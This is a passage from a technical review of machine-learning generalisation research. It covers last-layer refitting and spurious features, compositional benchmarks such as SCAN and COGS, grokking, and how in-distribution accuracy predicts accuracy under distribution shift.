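These comparisons are harder to interpret than the one with lines. The in-distribution test for the Llama mathematics model used 500 problems that each appeared ten times in its fine-tuning data, so it measured fit to the training examples. For GPT-OSS, the paper is inconsistent about whether the mathematics questions in MMLU count as familiar or shifted. TALE also needs labelled examples from Q to choose the layers, so the gains show which layers do harm on a known new task but could not have been used to prepare a model for an unknown one.

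The proposed explanation concerns the geometry of the network's internal states. Each transformer layer adds an update to a running state, so deleting the layer skips that update. Sharma and colleagues measured the distances between the states of different words. These distances differed between shifted and familiar inputs, and the difference grew through the layers. Deletion brought the distances back towards their familiar values. When the team trained on coefficients between 1 and 2 and tested on the range from −1 to 1, deletion increased the distances towards those seen in training, so its effect was not just to shrink large states.

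Gradually shrinking one layer's update raised MMLU accuracy from 36.7% to 38.9%, with intermediate settings mostly scoring in between. The gain is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of removing a layer.

The rest of the evidence for the geometric account is weaker. Layer 3 of the Llama mathematics model showed the most striking amplification, enlarging the states by a median factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on religion questions. But TALE kept that layer and deleted layer 25, whose factor on religion questions was only 1.09. In another test, Sharma and colleagues inserted a linear map that approximately reversed layer 23. Accuracy was 36.0% with the layer, 37.8% without it and 37.5% with both the layer and the map. But reversing a layer is almost the same as deleting it, so the two should give similar results whatever makes the layer harmful.

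### Refitting the last layer

Deleting a layer removes its useful effects along with its harmful ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept all the features and changed only how the network weighs them. Their method, deep feature reweighting, treats a classifier as a feature extractor followed by one linear layer. They trained the whole network by ERM, discarded the linear layer, and fitted a new one to the frozen features using a small dataset in which every group, such as waterbirds on land, was equally common.

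| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI, grouped by negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting did about as well as group DRO, which trains the entire network. Average accuracy, which reflects in-distribution performance, fell on every dataset. The new weights were therefore better than the old ones for the rare groups but worse for P. Similarly, in the linear example, the weight of 0.8 on X₂ was right until X₂ changed.

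Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could evidently recognise the birds, but it had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it may have had much of this ability before it was trained on Waterbirds.

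To rule that out, they trained a small network from scratch on images with a digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label, the network misclassified every image in the worst group. A linear probe fitted to balanced data could still classify the harder picture from the network's features if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck, the pictures Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate extreme simplicity bias. When the digit agreed with the label in only 99% of the training images, the probe could classify the vehicles as well. The network thus failed completely to learn the core feature only when the correlation was perfect and the two features differed greatly in complexity.

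In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same method to study what robust training changes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they refitted both last layers, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%. On six datasets, including the chest images with tubes, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. The advantage of robust training had therefore come mostly from better last-layer weights rather than better features. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. So on these datasets, training that lowered the ID error also improved the features needed for the rare groups, which counts against the component claim.

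*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the two stages, and kept the amount of data constant. Refitting gave a clear improvement only when the second stage was more balanced than the first. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained by ERM on data with the same balance. Some previous studies had reported that refitting helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, which would be surprising because such data contain no new information about which features to trust. The methods that had seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to balance them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

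### Unlearned, unused or lost between layers

Researchers have not settled whether networks more often fail to learn a core feature or learn it but fail to use it. The refitting experiments suggest that failure to use it is more common, but most of those networks had been pretrained on large collections of images or text, and most of the training sets contained some counterexamples to the spurious correlation. The theory in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a failure to learn, in which a two-layer network quickly learns the spurious feature but hardly moves from its random starting point on the core feature. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that an ordinary classifier can minimise its loss with a few spurious features, whereas a model that has to reproduce the whole input must learn the core features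 too. Such a model may still give core and spurious features unequal weight when it classifies.

Refitting also has limits on photographs. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of one such network on stylised images that lacked the usual textures, and the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4%. Zhang and Bottou improved performance by joining separately trained networks, which also suggests that the last layer of a single run lacks features useful elsewhere.

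Some of the missing information may still exist earlier in the network. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear probes to every layer of frozen networks, using labelled data from the shifted distribution, and compared the best intermediate layer with the usual last-layer refit. For ResNets, the intermediate layer was better by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and 6.3 on the worst-performing group in a dataset of faces. For vision transformers, the differences on the first three datasets were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. Nonlinear probes gave similar results, so the later layers of the ResNets had apparently discarded information or made it harder to use. In such cases, refitting the last layer underestimates what the network has learned.

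Early layers also contain spurious features. *SpurAudio* (2026), an audio benchmark in which the background noise changes between training and testing, tests each stage of two networks. Accuracy was already lower on unfamiliar backgrounds when the classifier used only the first layer's output. The gap was largest, at about 10 points, when it used the final representation.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes another failure to use information, this time in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It examines 83 cases in which altering the image hardly changed one model's output. In each of six models, a linear probe on the part that processes images could tell altered from original images with 72% to 79% accuracy, although the answers seldom changed. The paper calls this a routing failure because the same models respond to visual changes in other cases. However,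 the probe only detected that an image had been altered, which is easier than extracting the evidence needed for the answer. The experiment also did not compare a training distribution with a shifted one, so it does not measure how often such failures cause errors after a shift.

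## Systematic generalisation: new combinations of known parts

A network can contain every feature a task needs and still fail when an input combines familiar parts in a new way. Systematic generalisation is success on such inputs. Someone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean will also understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it.

This differs from robustness to spurious features. In Waterbirds, the background points to the wrong label after the shift, whereas both words in "jump twice" mean what they meant in training. This is a covariate shift to commands that had probability zero under P, as with the Finnish emails, except that here the training data contain all the words. A learner that combines words by fixed rules can work out the answer, but low training loss does not require combining them that way. The guarantee that Aaronson and colleagues proved for sparse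 rules does not help either, because it requires P and Q to have the same joint distribution over the relevant features, and a new combination changes that distribution.

### A lookup table and a rule

Suppose the training data consist of five commands, all equally common, and the actions they stand for:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk | WALK |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
| run | RUN |
| run twice | RUN RUN |
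| jump | JUMP |

One model is a lookup table that stores the five pairs. If a command is missing from the table, the model drops the last word and looks up the rest. Another model stores the meanings of "walk", "run" and "jump", plus the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times.

Both models give every training command its correct actions with probability 1, so both have a training loss of zero. They also have zero loss on any held-out sample from P, because P contains only these five commands. But they differ on "jump twice", which makes them a small example of underspecification. The table falls back on "jump" and outputs JUMP, while the rule outputs JUMP JUMP.

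A preference for small models would favour the rule if the vocabulary were large. For 100 verbs and 10 modifiers like "twice", a complete table needs 1,100 entries, while the model with rules needs only 100 meanings and 10 rules. For the five commands above, the table has five entries and the model with rules has four, so the preference would be weak.

### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned this thought experiment into a benchmark called SCAN. Its 20,910 commands are built from 13 words, and each corresponds to one sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, in 180 configurations with five runs each. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration for each way of splitting the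 commands.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | "Turn left" within longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in full | "Jump" within longer commands | 1.2% |

All these networks had at least 95% accuracy on their training commands. The configuration that did best overall had more than 99.5% training accuracy in each of these experiments, but 0.08% accuracy on the new uses of "jump".

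The networks were good at the kind of recombination that the random split tests. Training on only 4% of the commands, about 840, was enough for 93% accuracy on the rest. The split by length is harder partly because the networks stop too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. The command "turn left" occurred only by itself in training, but the action of turning left also occurred in the output for many other commands, such as "walk left". The action of jumping occurred only in the output for "jump". So the network did better with "turn left" because it had seen the action in varied contexts, which a network that had learned the rules would not have needed.

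Even the network that succeeded with "turn left" had not learned a consistent rule. In a typical run, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The network apparently failed on "jump" because it did not represent jumping as the same kind of action as running. Lake and Baroni measured the cosine similarity between the network's vectors for different commands, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The nearest command to "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73, but the nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

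Lake and Baroni concede that one isolated example may give a network too little evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalise well, but they improved gradually and needed more examples than a system applying a rule would.

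### COGS

SCAN's language is tiny. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a larger fragment of English and requires a network to translate each sentence into a logical formula representing who did what. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the generalisation test covers 21 kinds of gap.

Most of the gaps are *lexical*, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Three of the gaps are *structural*, meaning that the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. The other two involve deeper nesting of phrases than in training.

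A Transformer scored 35% accuracy on the generalisation test, and two recurrent networks scored 32% and 16%. All three scored between 96% and 99% on held-out data from P. The standard deviation between random seeds was 6 to 8 points on the generalisation test but negligible on P. Accuracy on the structural gaps was at or near zero.

Kim and Linzen also tried a Transformer with five times as many parameters, which did no better. Using 100 training examples for each special word instead of one improved accuracy substantially, but only for the lexical gaps.

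The hedgehog example also shows that the distinction between new combinations and spurious features isn't sharp. "Hedgehog" is always a subject in the training data, so a network could learn that role as part of the word's meaning. That association would fail in the test like any other spurious correlation.

### Training choices that hid better generalisation

The low scores on COGS depended heavily on when training stopped. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out data from P stops improving. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) disabled early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else. The Transformer's accuracy on the generalisation test rose from 35% to 65%. Further changes, including to the learning rate and the scale of the embeddings (the vectors that represent words and their positions), raised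 it to 81%.

Held-out data from P could not have revealed these improvements. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the embeddings on COGS:

| Scaling | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings scaled up | 100% | 78% |
| No scaling | 100% | 62% |
| Position embeddings scaled down | 100% | 80% |

This is a tie on P rather than a reversal, so it supports only a weak form of the ranking claim. It also counts against the idea that lowering the training loss further is harmful in itself, because continuing to train after accuracy on P had levelled off nearly doubled accuracy on new combinations.

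Csordás and colleagues also found that the loss on new combinations can rise during training even as accuracy improves. This happened on COGS and on CFQ, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries. Suppose a network gets 60 of 100 cases right, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 2 on the others. Its overall loss is 0.92. If it later gets 70 right with an average loss of 0.05, but its average loss on the other 30 is 6, the overall loss is about 1.84. The network has become more accurate but also more confident in its remaining mistakes, so whether its OOD performance improved depends on the measure used.

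Some of the gains came from the architecture. An ordinary Transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it may have to learn the same operation several times in order to apply it at different steps. Sharing the weights between layers removes this problem. A second change was encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. On a version of SCAN with up to 26 actions in training, the ordinary Transformer had 30% accuracy on longer sequences, and a Transformer with both changes had 100%. With the original limit of 22 actions, which leaves more combinations out of the training data, the improved version had only 20%. On the two hardest splits of CFQ, no version exceeded 11%. Poor training choices had hidden much of the networks' ability, but they did not explain all of the failures.

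Scores also depend on the output format. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of COGS's logical formulas that strongly affect scores, and argues that they undermine COGS as a test of whether a network can interpret sentences. A network might combine the meanings correctly but be marked wrong because of how it has to write them down.

### Training across many small grammars

Another approach is to change the training task so that only a model that recombines parts can reach a low loss. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with a standard Transformer of about 1.4 million parameters. Their method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, uses 100,000 training episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network receives 14 examples of commands with their outputs and then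 has to respond to new commands that follow the same grammar.

A word such as "dax" might stand for a red circle in one episode and for "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising its meaning does not lower the loss across episodes. The network has to infer the meaning from the examples in the current episode and combine it with the meanings of the other words.

On a test with a new grammar, 25 people gave the correct output in 80.7% of cases and the network in 82.4%. The numbers are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training data at about the rate people made them. The most systematic of ten networks made no mistakes when it gave its most probable answers.

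The SCAN and COGS experiments used a simpler version that shuffled word meanings between episodes. The table shows error rates for networks with the same Transformer architecture.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, same distribution | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| COGS, same distribution | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
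| COGS, lexical gaps | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The ordinary networks were better on P and much worse on new combinations, as the ranking claim predicts, but the differences on P were tiny. The 6.08% error rate for ordinary training is also far lower than Kim and Linzen's original results would suggest.

Meta-learning did not help with SCAN's longer sequences or COGS's three structural gaps, where the error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, even if its commands are new. In effect, the training distribution now includes the kind of recombination that the test requires. A designer who knows that kind in advance can train for it, but the method gives no general ability to handle other kinds.

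### Scale or coverage

Larger datasets are usually more varied, so when larger models generalise better, it is hard to tell whether scale or variety is responsible. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 separated the two effects.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) argues that COGS's structural gaps are hard because of its training data rather than a weakness in Transformers. COGS contains many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" use the same construction, and "a cat on a mat" uses another. A network sees many different nouns as subjects and can infer that a new noun may be one too, but it sees so few constructions as subjects that it has little evidence that a new construction may be one.

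To test this, Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS and made over a hundred variants of SCAN. Accuracy on new combinations correlated with the number of constructions equally strongly in lexical and structural tests. Adding new ways to build noun phrases also helped networks handle phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects.

One objection is that structural tests are unfair because the training data do not determine the answer. Moisio and colleagues consider this objection too strict, since it would rule out the kind of inference the tests are meant to measure. They also mention a 2025 finding by Jabbar and colleagues that pretrained language models have no trouble with the "cake on the plate" test. Those models had seen such phrases as subjects in other text, so the structure was not new.

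Images give a similar result. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, independently varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of their combinations that appeared in training. Variety drove generalisation to new combinations, while the amount of data alone did not. With enough combinations, the networks represented an image as a sum of parts, such as one vector for its colour and another for its shape. If that holds exactly, then

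blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle,

so three combinations determine the fourth. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100. Uselis and colleagues prove that this structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. Two families of large pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have the structure only in part.

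*CompoWorld* (2026) compares two language-model agents, one fine-tuned on 1,000 recorded attempts at tasks in single software environments and the other on 1,000 attempts at tasks in environments that had been joined together. The second did better on all four benchmarks, scoring 33.3% against 12.8% on a test of automation tasks. Single-environment training slightly lowered performance on two benchmarks compared with no fine-tuning. However, tasks in joined environments are also more complex, so the second model may simply have learned more from each example.

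High scores on new combinations can also be misleading. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small Transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters. The functions included *filter*, which keeps only the vowels, *mode*, which returns the most frequent letter, and *sort*. Applying filter, mode and sort in that order to "banana" gives "a", and so does applying mode, sort and filter. The two sequences give the same result for any string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network that has seen one of them can often get the other right without combining the functions.

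The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training examples and 90% to 100% on new strings with familiar sequences. When Pruthi and colleagues split the data so that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, accuracy on new sequences fell to nearly zero for networks trained only on final outputs. They counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of strings. Larger networks showed similar trends.

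Coverage had a separate effect. Accuracy was lower the more each function's position or neighbours differed between training and test, including in networks that had learned to write out every intermediate result. Adding equivalent programs to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, clearly improved its predictions of what unseen programs would output, which suggests that equivalence matters outside toy problems too.

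These experiments favour coverage over sheer scale as the explanation. But better coverage also makes the test more like the training data, so success with good coverage is weaker evidence that a model can handle a real shift than the word "compositional" might suggest.

### Grokking

A network that has fitted its training data without learning the rule may still learn it with further training. The best-known example is *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. Researchers often study it with modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 97, then 5 + 95 gives 3, and there are 97² = 9,409 ordered pairs of inputs. Researchers train a small network on about half of these pairs and test it on the rest.

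The network soon answers every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stays low. After many more training steps, its accuracy on those other pairs rises sharply, although its training accuracy has not changed.

One explanation relies on weight decay, which makes the optimiser minimise

R_train(θ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that memorising a pair takes one unit of squared weight and that a circuit for modular addition takes 1,000 units, however many pairs there are. For 4,704 training pairs, memorising costs 4,704 units, so the rule is much cheaper. For 500 pairs, memorising is cheaper. If the rule is cheaper but harder to find, the network memorises first and the penalty then moves it slowly towards the rule. Neel Nanda, who has studied such networks, thinks that they may build up the rule gradually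 even though test accuracy rises suddenly.

Weight decay may not fully explain grokking. Other researchers attribute it to the network shifting from learning with weights close to their random starting values to learning features suited to the task.

Grokking does not prove that training loss and generalisation are unrelated, though some people take it that way. The test pairs are a random half of the same table as the training pairs, so the late rise in test accuracy closes a generalisation gap. The task does not shift, which makes the experiment closer to SCAN's random split than to its "jump" split. A network that has grokked the addition of two numbers might still fail when it has to add three.

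The optimiser can also keep making progress while training accuracy stays constant, because cross-entropy and the penalty can both keep falling after every answer is correct. With λ = 0.0001 in the example above, moving from memorisation to the rule lowers the penalty from about 0.47 to 0.10. The network therefore generalises while the training objective is still falling. Grokking is good evidence that near-perfect training accuracy does not determine which solution the network learns, but it does not show that optimisation pushes the network away from the rule. Here the objective includes weight decay and favours the rule, although weight decay made features less transferable in Zhang and Bottou's experiments.

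### When memorising helps

A rule for addition gives the sum of every pair of numbers, so storing each sum separately wastes weights. But some facts do not follow from any rule, and Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising such facts can help a model handle new combinations.

Suppose a model has to predict the total value of the parts in each example. It has seen parts A and B often and has learned that they are worth 2 and 3. Part R occurs once, together with A, and the total is 7, so R must be worth 5. Part S occurs once, with B, and the total is 4, so S is worth 1. The model can now predict 6 for R and S together, although it has never seen that pair.

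If it had treated R as worthless, its squared error on the one training example with R would have been 25. That error would add less than 0.001 to the average loss over 32,000 training examples, but the average loss would be 25 on test examples that all contain R.

Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many more features than training examples. If the labels have noise with variance σ², and each test example combines t rare features that each occurred once in training, the OOD loss is at most roughly tσ².

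They then tested neural networks on a similar task, which was to add the labels of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. Ten were characters from other alphabets, each with an arbitrary label from 0 to 9, and each appeared in only one training example. Each test example combined two of these ten images.

| Network | Weight decay | Training loss | Loss on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
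| Processes each image separately, then adds the outputs | None | 0.0004 | 0.18 |
| Same | Strong | 0.0245 | 2.87 |
| Processes each image separately, then combines features in a two-layer network | None | 0.0010 | 0.14 |
| Same | Strong | 0.0264 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together | None | 0.0023 | 22.97 |
| Same | Strong | 0.0375 | 23.65 |

In each pair of rows, the network with the lower training loss also has the lower loss on new combinations, contrary to the ranking claim. The component claim has more support, because whatever the first two networks use to store the ten characters hardly affects the training loss but greatly affects the loss on new combinations. This evidence is indirect, since strong weight decay changes the whole network and not just its memory of rare examples.

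Memorising is not enough. The last network fitted the training data almost as well as the others but failed on new combinations, because its architecture mixes the three images from the first layer onwards. The test also reused the same ten images, so the networks never had to recognise a new drawing of a rare character. Zhou and colleagues add that memorising can do harm if a rare example has the wrong label or contains a spurious correlation.

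### Progress on ARC-AGI-2

Most of the failures described so far come from small networks trained on narrow artificial data, and recent results on ARC-AGI-2 cast doubt on whether they extend to AI systems in general. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply the same rule to another grid. Many of the puzzles combine several simple operations in an unfamiliar way. Leading AI systems scored 3.0% in May 2025 and 92.5% in July 2026. This improvement would be unexpected if, as one might conclude from SCAN, neural networks could not recombine what they know.

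We can't tell from the rise how much lower training loss contributed. Systems released more than a year apart can differ in size, training data, training methods and the amount of computation they use on each puzzle. Developers can also train them on the public ARC puzzles and many similar ones, which would bring the test closer to the training distribution, as the 100,000 grammars did for meta-learning. Training loss could then fall as the score rose without causing the rise.

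To isolate the effect of training loss, a researcher would need models with the same architecture and the same coverage of puzzle types but different training losses. The researcher would then test them, with equal computation, on puzzles whose rules are new to all of them. A second set of models, with equal losses but different coverage, would show how much of the gain came from the data.

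## How well accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

Image classification allows a cleaner comparison than ARC-AGI-2 because researchers can train many models on the same data and test each on both familiar and new images. The largest such comparisons are the strongest evidence against the ranking claim.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of distributions P and Q, they trained models on data from P, measured accuracy on held-out data from P and on data from Q, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

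They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.87% into 3, so a rise from 97.7% to 99.87% is as large on this scale as one from 50% to 84.1%. After rescaling, the models for many pairs lay close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD results that the line accounts for.

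| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
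| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy can be much lower on new data than on familiar data even when the R² between the two is high. Models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, the test set that Recht and colleagues built, but most pairs of models kept the same ranking.

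Both axes show accuracy on held-out data, so the plots do not directly test whether training loss ranks models correctly. Training error can't usefully rank networks when many of them have almost none. In the study's closest test, Miller and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Training loss normally falls from epoch to epoch, and the networks moved up the same line as they trained. Changing a model's size, its regularisation or the amount of training data also moved it along the line.

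Under some shifts, models' ID and OOD accuracies did not fall along a line. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation. When random noise was added independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

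A line with a very high R² can distinguish good networks from poor ones but still be of little help in choosing among models that are almost equally accurate. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, which is about 0.9 percentage points at 90% accuracy. If ID results have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, R² is 0.998. Among models whose ID results have a standard deviation of only 0.02, or about 0.35 points, R² is 0.14.

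This is why accuracy on the line is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Their copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same ID accuracy, and it barely predicted their accuracy on pixelated images. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar result for *provenance shift*, in which label frequencies within each data source change. Across five runs with different random seeds, the size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy on Q well, but worst-group accuracy on P did not correlate strongly with it. Five runs are too few to say much about models that differ more widely.

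### Why the models might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which the line can be derived. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the input be yμ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ · x. Its ID accuracy is

Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

so its probit-scaled accuracy is θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now suppose that the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes σ to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

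probit of OOD accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of ID accuracy + (β/(γσ)) × (θ · Δ)/‖θ‖.

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. In d dimensions it is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for the 100,000 dimensions in the simulation, so the second term is almost zero and every linear classifier lies near a line with slope α/γ. With the simulation's values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy drops to 87.5% out of distribution, and one with 80% drops to 72.2%. Both lose more than 7 points, but the first is still more accurate.

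This argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the models' weights. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can choose Δ to break the line. Reversing a spurious feature also violates the assumption, because the change is along an input that training has weighted heavily. In the linear example with X₁ and X₂, the predictor that relies more on X₂ does better before the reversal and worse after it. The theorem explains how lines can arise, but it doesn't show that a new shift will produce one.

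The Ben-David bound does not explain the lines either. It only limits how far OOD error can be from ID error, so it predicts OOD accuracy precisely only when the two are nearly equal. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested how closely such bounds match real networks. They trained about 12,000 image networks by ERM on three datasets, using 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and weight decay for each set of training domains. They then estimated the bound's terms from each network's internal features.

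The networks mostly satisfied the theory's assumption that a single classifier can do well on both distributions. The bounds were still loose because the distance term was often large even when a network did well on the new images. This term is large when a classifier can use the network's features to tell the old images from the new ones. The theory was therefore of limited use for predicting which networks would succeed.

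Vedantam and colleagues found that in-distribution (ID) accuracy was a useful predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but networks with the same ID accuracy still varied considerably in OOD accuracy. Several quantities without a supporting theory also predicted OOD accuracy fairly well, including how uncertain a network's predictions were and how much its outputs changed when the input changed slightly.

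### Effective robustness

If ordinary training puts models on a line, a method that claims to improve robustness should do more than move a model further up it. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues had introduced, is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the accuracy the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − L(ID accuracy of f),

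where L is the line fitted to ordinary models, converted back from the probit scale. If the line predicts 72% for a model and it scores 75%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily worth using. Miller and colleagues show that replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses can move it above the line. Suppose a ten-class model on the line has 90% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy, and the line also passes through 10% on both, the accuracy of random guessing. If the model guesses half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 45%. The line predicts 41.3% OOD accuracy for an ID accuracy of 50%, so the altered model has gained 3.7 points of effective robustness while getting worse on both distributions.

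More data from P does not seem to increase effective robustness. CIFAR-10 networks trained on between 1% and 80% of the training set all lay on the same line. Data from elsewhere sometimes helps. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on three other datasets. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the networks became more accurate but stayed on the line for models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned from ImageNet to recognise objects from many viewpoints, which would help with photographs from new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

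They also tested models *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the task's own dataset. ImageNet networks can classify CIFAR-10 images this way because ImageNet includes the same classes. Nothing in these networks' training favored the original CIFAR-10 test set over its reproduction. They lay above the usual line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets, but still did somewhat worse on the reproduction. So part of the usual drop probably comes from fitting P, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

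CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, can also classify zero-shot by comparing an image with a written description of each class. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line on the CIFAR-10 reproduction, but CLIP has done much better on other shifts. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which Alex Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where more of the same data only moved networks along the line.

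Fine-tuning can remove this advantage. Miller and colleagues report results from Andreassen and colleagues, who tracked pretrained models during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. As fine-tuning lowered the models' loss on P, they became more accurate but lost effective robustness, moving back towards the line.

### Inverse correlations on tissue images

If models that rely more on a spurious feature do better on P and worse on Q, the plot should slope downwards. Large studies had almost never found such a slope, and one common explanation was that real benchmarks contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues argued that the choice of models in those studies had also hidden it.

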